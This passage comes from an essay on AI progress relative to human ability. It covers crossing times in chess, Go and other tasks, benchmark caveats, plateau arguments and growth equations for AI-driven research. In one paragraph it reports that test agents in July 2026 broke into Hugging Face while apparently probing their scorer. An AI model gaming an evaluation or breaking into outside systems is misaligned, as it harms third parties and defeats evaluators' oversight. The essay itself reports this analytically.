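and a player who is 400 points ahead is a 10-to-1 favourite, while one who is 800 points ahead is a 100-to-1 favourite. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at about 800, an average player at 1500, a professional at 2200 and the highest human rating on record, which Magnus Carlsen reached in 2014, at 2882.

In Elo points, the average chess player is a third of the way from the beginner to Carlsen. In odds of beating the beginner, the average player is a 56-to-1 favourite and Carlsen is about a 160,000-to-1 favourite, so the average player has covered less than 0.05 per cent of the distance. Both descriptions are correct, and nothing about chess makes either one the true width of the human range.

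The same ambiguity affects the speed of progress. Chess programs rose from about 800 Elo points in 1957 to 2902 in 2006, an average of 43 points a year. This is linear growth in Elo points but exponential growth in odds, which rise tenfold about every nine years. The choice of measure also affects mathematical models of AI progress. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) discusses a standard growth equation, dA/dt = kA^r, where A is a measure of capability, k is a constant and r determines the kind of growth. Growth is linear when r = 0 and exponential when r = 1, so the same chess record gives r = 0 if the modeller measures capability in Elo points and r = 1 if the modeller uses odds.

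Comparisons between animals also depend on whether you use ratios or differences. Alexander cited a measure of brain size relative to body size on which mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (fivefold against threefold), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference (5 points against 2).

The time AI takes to cross the human range doesn't depend on the scale used to measure skill. If two scales rank players in the same order, the first machine to beat a beginner and the first to beat the champion are the same on both, and so is the number of years between them. That number does depend on how many people were working on the problem and how fast their computers were, which matters a lot when using past crossings to predict new ones.

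### Five slow crossings and a fast one

AI Impacts' *Range of human performance*, an index of the group's work on the subject, lists five tasks for which the group has estimated how long AI took to cross the human range.

| Task | Start | End | Crossing time | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 years | The program only drew with the champion |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 years | The 1957 rating has no clear source |
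| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 years | Early programs had no official ratings |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | About 20 years | The end mark is a strong professional |
| Diagnosing diabetic retinopathy | 1996 | 2016 | About 20 years | The start mark is already near expert level |

*Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, by AI Impacts, dates the start of the crossing to 1956, when Arthur Samuel demonstrated on American television a program that could easily beat novices. It dates the end to 1994, when Chinook drew six games against the world champion, Marion Tinsley, before he withdrew with pancreatic cancer. Because Chinook never beat Tinsley, a stricter judge could date the end to 2007, when researchers worked out a way of playing from the opening position that can never lose. The crossing would then have taken 51 years.

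Many people would say that AI finished crossing the human range in chess in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. That gives a crossing time of 40 years. AI Impacts uses 2006 instead, which gives 49 years, because winning one match does not prove that a machine has the higher rating. In 2006 a program called Rybka was rated 2902 and Kasparov 2851. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, which draws on the same Swedish ratings list, shows another program passing human level by 2005 and rates the best home-computer program of 1984 at 1631. Machines had therefore overtaken the average player by 1984 at the latest, and needed roughly two more decades to overtake the best.

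Alexander pointed out that long after Deep Blue's victory, a person and a computer playing as a team could still beat either one playing alone. Human help stopped being useful around 2014, about 17 years after the match, though no single game settles the date. Programs kept improving at about the same rate after they left the human range. They gained another 656 points between 2006 and July 2020, or 47 a year, compared with an average of 43 a year while crossing it.

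Progress in Go was much less even. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, infers from experts' estimates that programs played better than beginners by 1987, and ends the crossing in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. Programs took most of those thirty years to reach amateur strength. Alexander recalled that in 1997 the best program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone handicap. As of September 2015, no program had beaten a professional on equal terms. Six months later, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by four games to one. Timed from professional level instead of beginner level, the crossing would look very fast.

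StarCraft is a video game in which players build armies and fight in real time. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, thinks that from the game's release in 1998 programmers could have written a bot able to beat a new player, though he relies on private conversations for this. His end point is December 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat the professional known as MaNa 5–0. MaNa had finished that year's championship circuit in about 13th place, so the crossing was incomplete, and Korzekwa describes AlphaStar's level as high professional even though he labels it superhuman in his table. The end date also depends on the rules, since a cap on AlphaStar's speed would have changed it. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) largely agreed with critics who said that AlphaStar won because it controlled its units faster and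 more accurately than any person can.

Doctors diagnose diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the back of the eye, from photographs. Aysja Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* estimates that an average ophthalmologist detects 82 per cent of cases and correctly clears 95 per cent of healthy eyes. The first algorithm, in 1996, scored 88.4 and 83.5 per cent on these measures, so it caught more disease than the doctors but raised more than three times as many false alarms. In late 2016 a Google algorithm scored 97.5 and 93.4 per cent. Johnson says AI took about ten years to cross the human range, but the dates she gives are twenty years apart. And since the 1996 algorithm was already close to expert level, those twenty years cover only the top of the range.

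Image classification went much faster. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in labelled categories, and a standard test allows five guesses at each label. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), AI took three years to go from passing an untrained person in 2012, with an error rate of 15.3 per cent, to passing a trained person in 2015, with 4.5 per cent. But both human levels are based on very few people. The untrained level is the median of five people, the researcher and some friends, and the trained level is the better of two annotators, who got 5.1 per cent wrong on 1,500 images. AI's winning margin in 2015 would come to about nine images in that sample, roughly the error expected from chance. If thousands of people trained at the task from childhood, as they do at chess, the best human score might be much better and AI might take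 longer to cross the range.

### Why a general system might cross faster

Four of the five tasks in the index are games. Grace recognised this limitation in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (2015). She added backgammon, where AI took about two decades to cross the human range, and noted that machine translation and automatic driving also seemed to be moving gradually through it. She thought the record suggested that general AI would take some time to get from the competence of a minimum-wage worker to that of an AI researcher. Combining many narrow skills that each improve gradually would not obviously produce more sudden progress.

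She also gave reasons why it might. Hardware may have driven most of the progress in chess and Go, whereas better algorithms or more training data might drive general AI. Old chess programs also made poor use of hardware. A program that searches by brute force must examine many times as many positions to look one move further ahead, so exponentially faster computers deepened its search only at a steady rate. Grace estimated that each doubling of computing power added 30 to 60 Elo points.

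For human brains, she very roughly estimated that each doubling in size is worth 300 points at chess. Brain size varies between people with a standard deviation of about 10 per cent, so on a logarithmic scale a brain of twice the usual size would be seven standard deviations above average. The correlation between brain size and intelligence is about one third, so this corresponds to a little over two standard deviations of intelligence, which she took to be worth about 300 points.

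Those two rates lead to very different forecasts. The human range in chess runs from 800 to 2882, or 2,082 points. A system that gains 30 to 60 points per doubling needs between 35 and 69 doublings to cross it, while one that gains 300 needs seven. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, the first system would take between 10 and 21 years and the second about two. Grace called each of her correlations problematic, and a pattern among people of different brain sizes need not hold for machines of different sizes. But the calculation shows that the 49 years in chess are a poor guide to a system that learns differently and whose computing power grows faster.

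### Recent systems

Newer tests seldom come with a full set of human scores, though a few have at least one. The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI series consists of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver works out a hidden rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new one. ARC-AGI-3 instead uses small interactive environments that the player must learn by exploring. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures time horizons.

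| Test | Human mark | Earlier result | Later result | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 60%, the average person | 3.0% (o3, May 2025) | 84.6% (February 2026) | 9 months |
| ARC-AGI-3 | People solve every environment | 0.50% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) | Under 6 months |
| METR's 50% time horizon | None; a skilled person's time is the unit | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4, March 2023) | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview, March 2026) | 3 years |

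AI's score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from almost zero to well above the average person's in nine months. It is less clear whether AI has also passed the best person, because that person's score lies somewhere between 60 and 100 per cent.

The foundation published its first ARC-AGI-3 scores in the paper *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) and later ones in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026). Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent in July, and the best score doubled over the next six weeks to GPT-6 Astra's 62.7 per cent. Astra got that score on the foundation's Standard harness, the software that presents the environments to every model in the same way. It scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features. The human mark represents the top of the human range, and there is no score for an average person or a beginner. We therefore can't tell when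 AI entered the human range on this test, only that it had not reached the top on the Standard harness by September.

No time horizon counts as human level, because a skilled person can work on a single project for years. The closest we can get to timing a crossing is to measure progress between lengths of work that matter to employers, and AI went from an hour's work to more than a working day's in about a year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, a horizon of 60 minutes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6, from a year later, a horizon of about 12 hours.

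METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, against about seven months over the whole series from 2019. The table's two end points imply about eight doublings in 36 months, or one every four and a half months. These figures have wide margins of error. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks, so the latest figure is only a lower bound. A 50 per cent horizon also describes work that the model fails half the time, a failure rate few employers would accept from a person.

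Comparing these months with the decades in chess doesn't show that crossings have become fifty times faster, because the two crossings cover different ranges. The chess crossing runs from a beginner to the best player who ever lived, in a game that people study all their lives, whereas the ARC-AGI-2 crossing runs from near zero to somewhat above average, on puzzles that most people first see when they take the test. The recent results do show that AI can now pass through the middle of the human range on an unfamiliar kind of problem within a year. There was little sign of this in Grace's examples from before 2012.

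### How crossing times mislead

AI may cross the human range more slowly than test scores suggest. Sarma and colleagues found that test material turns up in training data, and a model trained on the answers can seem to cross the range between one release and the next. Errors in the answer key can make progress look slower than it is. If one answer in twenty on the key is wrong, a perfect solver scores 95 per cent, and testers may mistake the missing points for a plateau in ability.

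Near the top of a test that stops at 100 per cent, a system slightly better than the best person looks the same as one that is vastly better. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, scored 98 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, the oldest test in the series. Chess ratings and time horizons don't have this limit, which is one reason to trust their later stages more.

The top of the human range can also rise as people learn from AI. AI Impacts thinks Carlsen's record rating is probably higher than it would have been without chess programs, since top players learn from them. Bilalic and Vaci (2024) analysed 2.8 million decisions by elite players in *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters* and likewise hold that AI has arguably improved human play. The effect on the crossing time in chess is small, because Carlsen's record is only 31 points above Kasparov's, which is less than a year's progress for the programs. The effect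 could be larger in a profession where AI tools make the best practitioners much better.

Comparisons often leave out the bottom of the human range. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, which compares people and programs in five areas, set out to place machines against beginners and average performers, but the plan had to change, partly because researchers had tested some programs only against experts. A crossing measured from expert level, as in the retinopathy case, will look shorter than one measured from beginner level.

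The choice of tasks introduces a bias that is harder to correct. Companies stage public contests when they expect to win, and researchers write new benchmarks at the edge of what current models can do. Both habits favour tasks on which AI is about to improve rapidly. Tasks that AI has been stuck on for decades don't appear in a list of completed crossings, because they have no end date. AI Impacts mentioned robotic grasping, where the specialist Aaron Dollar estimated that twenty years of work had covered less than 1 per cent of the distance to human level. Leaving out such cases makes the average crossing look shorter than it is.

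The most serious error is to assume that AI has crossed the human range in general because it has crossed it on one narrow task. AI overtook the trained annotator on ImageNet in 2015. Yet AIhub's *Image recognition accuracy* (2024), which describes work by David Mayo of MIT, reported that people still outperformed object-recognition models in real use, and that part of the problem was that testers had no measure of how difficult their images were. The contrast is starker in the ARC-AGI series. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, but a preview version of it scored 0.37 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 when that test appeared in March 2026. Anyone who had treated the first score as a measure of general reasoning would have expected the second to be far higher. How long AI takes to cross the whole range depends on its slowest skill, and for tasks such as running a project over several years,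 nobody has yet defined the levels of human performance needed to time a crossing.

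## Whether AI would level off near human ability

AI will presumably stop improving somewhere, but a plateau at human level requires the ceiling to fall within the range of ability that people happen to have. Ord gives a standard equation for growth that levels off:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

Here A is capability, k sets the initial speed of growth and K is the height of the ceiling. Dividing by A gives a proportional growth rate of k(1 − A/K). Without a ceiling, the rate would be k. It is only 1 per cent lower than that when A is a hundredth of K, and half of it when A is half of K. One can therefore infer very little from the early part of the curve about the height of the ceiling, which Ord notes could be many orders of magnitude above the starting point.

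Nothing in the equation connects K with human ability, so anyone who expects AI to level off near human level must find a connection or rely on coincidence. Some connections are plausible. People write the text that AI systems learn from and judge the results, and on some tasks people may already be close to the best possible performance. Genewein and colleagues nevertheless consider a plateau at or near human intelligence unlikely, at least for large groups of AI systems. They think diminishing returns or hard limits in scaling up effective compute are more likely to determine where AI levels off.

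### Learning from human examples

A language model first learns to predict the next word in text that people wrote. A model trained the same way on the games of mediocre chess players should play mediocre chess, because its training rewards it for reproducing their blunders. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this. If several experts contribute equally to the data and the model learns their combined habits exactly, it gives each answer as often as the experts do on average. Its score is then the average of theirs, so it can't exceed the best expert's.

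Lowering a setting called temperature, which controls how the model picks its answers, can break this cap. At temperature 1, the model picks each answer as often as it predicts that answer would appear in the data. Near zero, it always picks the most likely one. Suppose that each player finds the right move in a certain position 40 per cent of the time and otherwise plays one of six blunders, each 10 per cent of the time. At temperature 1, the model also finds the right move 40 per cent of the time. Near zero, it plays that move every time, because players choose it more often than any single blunder.

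Zhang and colleagues tested this on games played on Lichess, a free chess server, between January and October 2023. They trained three small models on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The models saw only the moves and results as text, never the board or the rules. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, set to three levels of strength. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models reached a rating of about 1500, roughly 500 and 200 points above the best players in their data. The third did not surpass the best players in its data.

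That failure shows the limits of voting, which removes the mistakes people make separately but keeps the ones they share. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who also makes random mistakes, whereas a 1500-rated player does not resemble a noisy 2000-rated one. They found that moves varied less in the data that included stronger players. They also caution that their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call the removal of separate mistakes skill denoising and add two other effects. In skill selection, a model draws on different experts for different questions, and in skill generalisation, it combines what they know to answer questions none of them could.

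AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go without human examples, starting with the rules and playing against itself. A neural network suggested promising moves and estimated who was winning, and a search then explored those suggestions several moves ahead. Because the search usually found better moves than the network's first guess, training adjusted the network to better match the search's choices and the actual result of the game. The improved network then guided a better search. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero outperformed the chess program Stockfish while searching 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Because AlphaZero did not learn from human play, human skill could not limit how good it became.

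But AlphaZero needed an exact simulation of its world and an undisputed winner, which most work lacks. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers extends the method to mathematics and programming. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers or runs the code, and training makes the successful lines of reasoning more likely. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training, which often consist of such exercises and carefully chosen data, have begun to use as much computing power as the initial training on human text, or more. The argument from imitation therefore applies to a shrinking share of how these systems learn.

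### Answers that nobody can check

Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores for its own attempts rather than on human examples, so progress may stall where nobody can score the work. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem. Developers lack a fast, detailed and reliable measure of general ability that still works when no person can produce a better answer for comparison. A pass-or-fail result also carries at most one bit of information, whether the task takes a minute or a year, so learning by trial and error becomes very slow as tasks get longer.

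Capable systems also find flaws in whatever measure developers use. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR concluded in August that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. Genewein and colleagues doubt that such cases are isolated bugs, because automated tests mostly cover behaviour their designers anticipated. They suggest generating tests automatically or judging systems by open-ended goals such as scientific progress, though feedback on those goals is sparse and slow.

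The evaluation problem would not necessarily stop AI at human level. People can often recognise good work they could not have done, as when someone who can't design a bridge sees that it carries traffic. So human judgement limits AI to what people can recognise as better, which is usually above what they can do. The limit is closer to human ability in fields where results take decades to appear and people must judge advice by how convincing it sounds. AI limited in this way would probably be very uneven, far beyond people in programming but near expert level in long-range policy.

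Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors, has proposed a limit tied more directly to people, which the DeepMind report calls the abstraction barrier. Today's models learn from concepts that people have already put into words and symbols. Lerchner argues that computation alone cannot discover fundamentally new concepts, because this takes an agent that has experiences and connects symbols with physical reality. Genewein and colleagues consider a modern model trained on an equally large body of text that contained only the science from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that such a model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus or the concept of universal gravitation.

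Hardly any person could do this either, which weakens the thought experiment. People took millennia to develop those concepts, and nearly everyone who uses them learned them from somebody else. A machine that couldn't cross the abstraction barrier could still master every existing field and combine ideas from all of them, which would put it far above the median person and between AGI and superintelligence. If developers overcame the barrier by letting AI run experiments, progress could still slow to the pace of laboratory work.

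Mathematics is a good place to look for AI work that surpasses that of the people it learned from, because a proof can be hard to find but much easier to check. Genewein and colleagues list several claims from 2026. OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. Claude and an OpenAI system produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about the minimum time needed to solve certain hard problems. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026), OpenAI released hundreds more manuscripts by the model behind its Navier–Stokes claim on 6 October, including a result on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture.

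Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A Lean check makes a faulty step very unlikely, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims. OpenAI warns that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, and mathematicians could not have reviewed 722 papers in a day, so those results are best treated as claims for now. If even a modest share of the proofs of open problems hold up, AI will have gone beyond what humans could teach it. That still would not refute Lerchner, because a new proof can be built entirely from existing concepts.

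### Tasks with little room above people

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers". Any ordinary computer can run any program if it has enough time and memory, and Deutsch thinks that people can likewise understand anything that can be understood. On his view, a machine could exceed people in speed and memory but not have a higher kind of understanding.

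Even if this is true, it doesn't imply that AI's abilities would level off. A computer that is a billion times slower than another can run the same programs, but it needs about 32 years to do what the faster one does in a second. DeepMind's standard for superintelligence is based on how much a system accomplishes in a given time, so a machine could meet it without understanding anything that people can't.

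Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a more testable argument in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They think few real tasks are like chess, where human limitations leave a machine so much room to do better. In other tasks, they argue, chance limits performance, and trained people are already near that limit. For example, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if those people worked in teams and had simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

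*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, then rated it again after a text chat with an AI or a human persuader that typically lasted about 14 minutes. AI shifted their views 8.2 points more than randomly chosen online workers did, 5.6 points more than the best performers from a persuasion tournament of 1,154 people, and 4.6 points more than elite debaters, who included four world champions. The debaters had picked the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours on research.

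Hackenburg and colleagues then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The debaters did not improve significantly, and the AI kept a 4.1-point lead. But the lead disappeared when the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length. Normally it replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54. The restriction reduced the number of factual claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to about 12.

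The results suggest that Narayanan and Kapoor were partly right about skill but wrong about how much it limits performance. The best debaters were as persuasive per word as the AI, but an AI can write faster. This advantage might be smaller in speech, where a listener can take in only so many claims a minute. The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months later. By then, they could no longer detect the effect of the human persuaders.

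These experiments do not test the exact prediction, because agreeing with a policy is not an act against one's own interest. The last experiment comes closer, since participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. But giving away pennies for a good cause is much milder than what Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind. The experiments are also relevant to the evaluation problem, because participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both kinds were about equally persuasive. Training AI on human approval in such conversations might therefore make it more persuasive without making it more truthful.

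In forecasting, chance does impose a ceiling. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true probability is q and the forecaster says p, then

expected score = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

For an event with a 70 per cent chance, a perfect forecaster scores 0.21 on average and one who says 60 per cent scores 0.22, so the second has little left to gain. But that chance depends on what information is available, and someone who knows more can often put it closer to 0 or 1. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which the best forecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as regular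 forecasters could 60 days ahead. The regular forecasters clearly had plenty of room to improve, and it is hard to know how much room the best still have.

In February, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters still outperformed AI and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that AI had reached parity with top human forecasters on its test, ForecastBench. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and other AIs came second and fifth. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, explains that parity on ForecastBench means the results are statistically indistinguishable, and compares the tournaments to exhibition matches rather than strict contests.

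There are other reasons for caution. *AI forecasting in 2026*, which compiles Metaculus's own analyses, finds that professional forecasters do better than AI. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* objects that many ForecastBench questions concern interest rates, share prices and similar series, where AI benefits from abundant past data. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the objection is reasonable. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts think AI is still worse than the top human forecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market.

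None of these comparisons tests AI against a trained human team with its own tools on geopolitical questions, and parity is not meaningful outperformance. The forecasting prediction therefore still holds so far, though by a much smaller margin than it would have a year ago. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, describes both predictions as falsified or soon to be, and for forecasting "soon to be" is more defensible than "falsified".

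In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say they are not claiming that AI progress will stop, and that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems. They also see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. By that comparison, AI could hardly ever pull ahead, since people could always adopt its answers. Genewein and colleagues considered defining superintelligence as the point where adding a large group of people to the system no longer improves its results, which would make the comparison informative.

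### Data, money and method

Other limits on AI progress have no particular connection with human ability. The supply of new text is growing more slowly than the models that learn from it, and Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that it will run out within the decade. Models can write more text, but repeated training on their own unselected output can make them stagnate or get worse. Developers can instead use computing power to find and check better answers, then train the next model on those, a method similar to AlphaZero's. Simulated environments also supply more data. Genewein and colleagues expect the shortage to slow progress at most, provided these methods work at a large enough scale.

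Money may be a tighter limit. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, up 77 per cent on 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Four more years of growth at that rate would take it to about $7 trillion a year, which the companies could hardly afford unless AI brought in enormous revenue. Electricity is also a limit. The largest operating AI data centre has a capacity of about 946 megawatts, according to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute. One ten times as large would need the output of nine or ten big nuclear reactors. Chips also lose time waiting for data from memory and other chips, and this gets worse as systems grow.

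But AI would not level off just because spending stopped growing. By Genewein and colleagues' figures, cheaper hardware and better algorithms alone would raise effective compute 4.5-fold a year, so a tenfold increase would take about 18 months instead of about a year. That rate is probably optimistic, because algorithms might improve more slowly if researchers could not afford larger experiments.

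The current method may also have a limit. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, says that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reports in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). Genewein and colleagues agree that the method needs additions, such as the ability to keep learning after training. They also list persistent faults, including invented facts and vulnerability to malicious instructions hidden in text, which have lessened with newer models but may be impossible to remove without a major change. If LeCun is right, progress would stop below human level in at least some skills until someone found a better method, and there is no obvious reason why progress with that method would stop at human level.

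A limit on resources or methods could still fall within the human range by coincidence, and the wider the range, the more likely this is. Suppose that AI is at the bottom of the range and that the limit is equally likely to fall anywhere within the next ten tenfold increases in effective compute. If crossing the range takes two of those increases, as Grace's rough estimate from human brain sizes implied for chess, the chance that AI levels off inside it is one in five. If crossing takes all ten, as the record of the old chess programs suggests, AI is certain to level off inside it. The even spread is an arbitrary assumption, but the example shows that a coincidence is improbable only if the human range is narrow.

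### Whether progress has slowed

If AI were already close to a ceiling, its progress should be slowing. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is one of the better measures of this because it combines many benchmarks. A statistical model uses all the recorded scores to estimate how capable each AI system is and how difficult each benchmark is, so an early system can be compared with a recent one even if no single test suits both. The scores below come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* (undated) and *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026).

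| Model | Date | Index | Points gained per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 16 |

The last column exaggerates how smooth the trend is, since it depends on which models are in the table and Epoch revises its scores slightly between editions. Epoch estimates that the best score has grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024, almost twice as fast as before. A later estimate, with data up to September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024. Neither estimate suggests that progress has slowed noticeably. If each tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points, a halt in spending growth would cut the yearly gain to about 10 points.

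El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, saw diminishing returns in the same period. He noted that the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while research spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. But MMLU scores can't exceed 100 per cent, so the yearly gains had to shrink. Still, spending has grown much faster than the Epoch index, and if spending can't keep growing, progress will probably slow.

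The index also needs tests that the best models can't yet complete. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch's collection of research-level mathematics problems, and Epoch then declared that tier saturated in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Unless researchers write harder tests quickly enough, the index could level off while the models keep improving.

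## How fast AI would improve if it did its own research

If AI systems did the research that produces better AI systems, each improvement could bring the next one sooner. Good and Chalmers both relied on this loop, but neither could say how fast it would run. If the loop speeds up, AI might get from human level to superintelligence in a year or two. But if the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than AI's ability to find them, getting there could take decades even if AI did all of its own research. Economists have an equation for research that distinguishes these two cases.

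### From human researchers to AI researchers

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to describe how research produces new technology. In Ord's notation, it is

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is each researcher's productivity. The other two numbers describe what slows research.

The first, λ, is at most 1 and measures "stepping on toes", where people working at the same time duplicate one another's efforts. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 52 per cent. The second, β, is greater than 0 and measures "fishing out", where ideas get harder to find because people find the easy ones first. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, the technology's percentage growth rate falls by 29 per cent each time the technology doubles. A fixed number of researchers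 therefore can't sustain even steady exponential growth. In Jones's account, technology has grown exponentially only because the population has too.

AI changes this because better technology can supply more researchers. Suppose that AI does research as well as a person, and let A be its efficiency, meaning the amount of work it does per unit of computing power. If C is the computing power available, then

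L = C × A

Doubling the efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same chips can run. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Chip factories and power stations take years to build, so modellers usually hold C constant. Everything in front of A is then a constant, k, and the result is the growth equation dA/dt = kA^r, with

r = 1 + λ − β

In the example, r is 1.1. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which raises the growth rate by 52 per cent. It also makes new ideas harder to find, which cuts the growth rate by 29 per cent. Together, these effects raise the growth rate by about 7 per cent. Growth accelerates whenever λ is greater than β.

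Many papers use the letter r for something else. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, and his co-authors use it for the ratio λ/β, as do Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. The ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. In the example it is 1.2, whereas the exponent is 1.1. Both numbers pass 1 at the same point, where λ equals β, so they agree on whether growth accelerates. They disagree on how quickly, because

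exponent = 1 + β × (ratio − 1)

To keep them apart, r stands here for the exponent, and λ/β is the returns ratio.

### How the exponent sets the interval

Suppose that efficiency starts to grow at a rate that would double it in a year if the rate never changed. For any r other than 1, the time it takes to grow by a factor of M is then

years = (M^(1−r) − 1) / ((1 − r) × ln 2)

| r | Time for a 1,000-fold gain | Time for the last doubling, from 500 to 1,000 |
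|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88 years | 27 years |
| 0.8 | 21.5 years | 3.7 years |
| 1 | 10 years | 1 year |
| 1.2 | 5.4 years | 3 months |
| 1.5 | 2.8 years | 2 weeks |

The first doubling takes 14 months when r is 0.5 and 10 months when r is 1.5, so the two cases would be hard to tell apart in the first year. But a thousandfold gain takes thirty times as long when r is 0.5 as when it is 1.5.

A developer running 1,000 human-level copies at human speed would need 10,000 times as much effective compute to run a million copies at ten times human speed. If the whole increase came from efficiency gains, it would take 38 years at an r of 0.8 and six years at an r of 1.2. Two forecasters could therefore agree about when human-level AI will arrive and what it will be able to do, but differ by decades on the length of the interval that follows because they disagree slightly about r.

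When r is above 1, the equation also predicts that efficiency becomes infinite after a finite time, for example 2.9 years at an r of 1.5. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes this prediction. Modellers generally expect the equation to describe part of AI's improvement well and then fail when AI reaches some limit.

### What the estimates say

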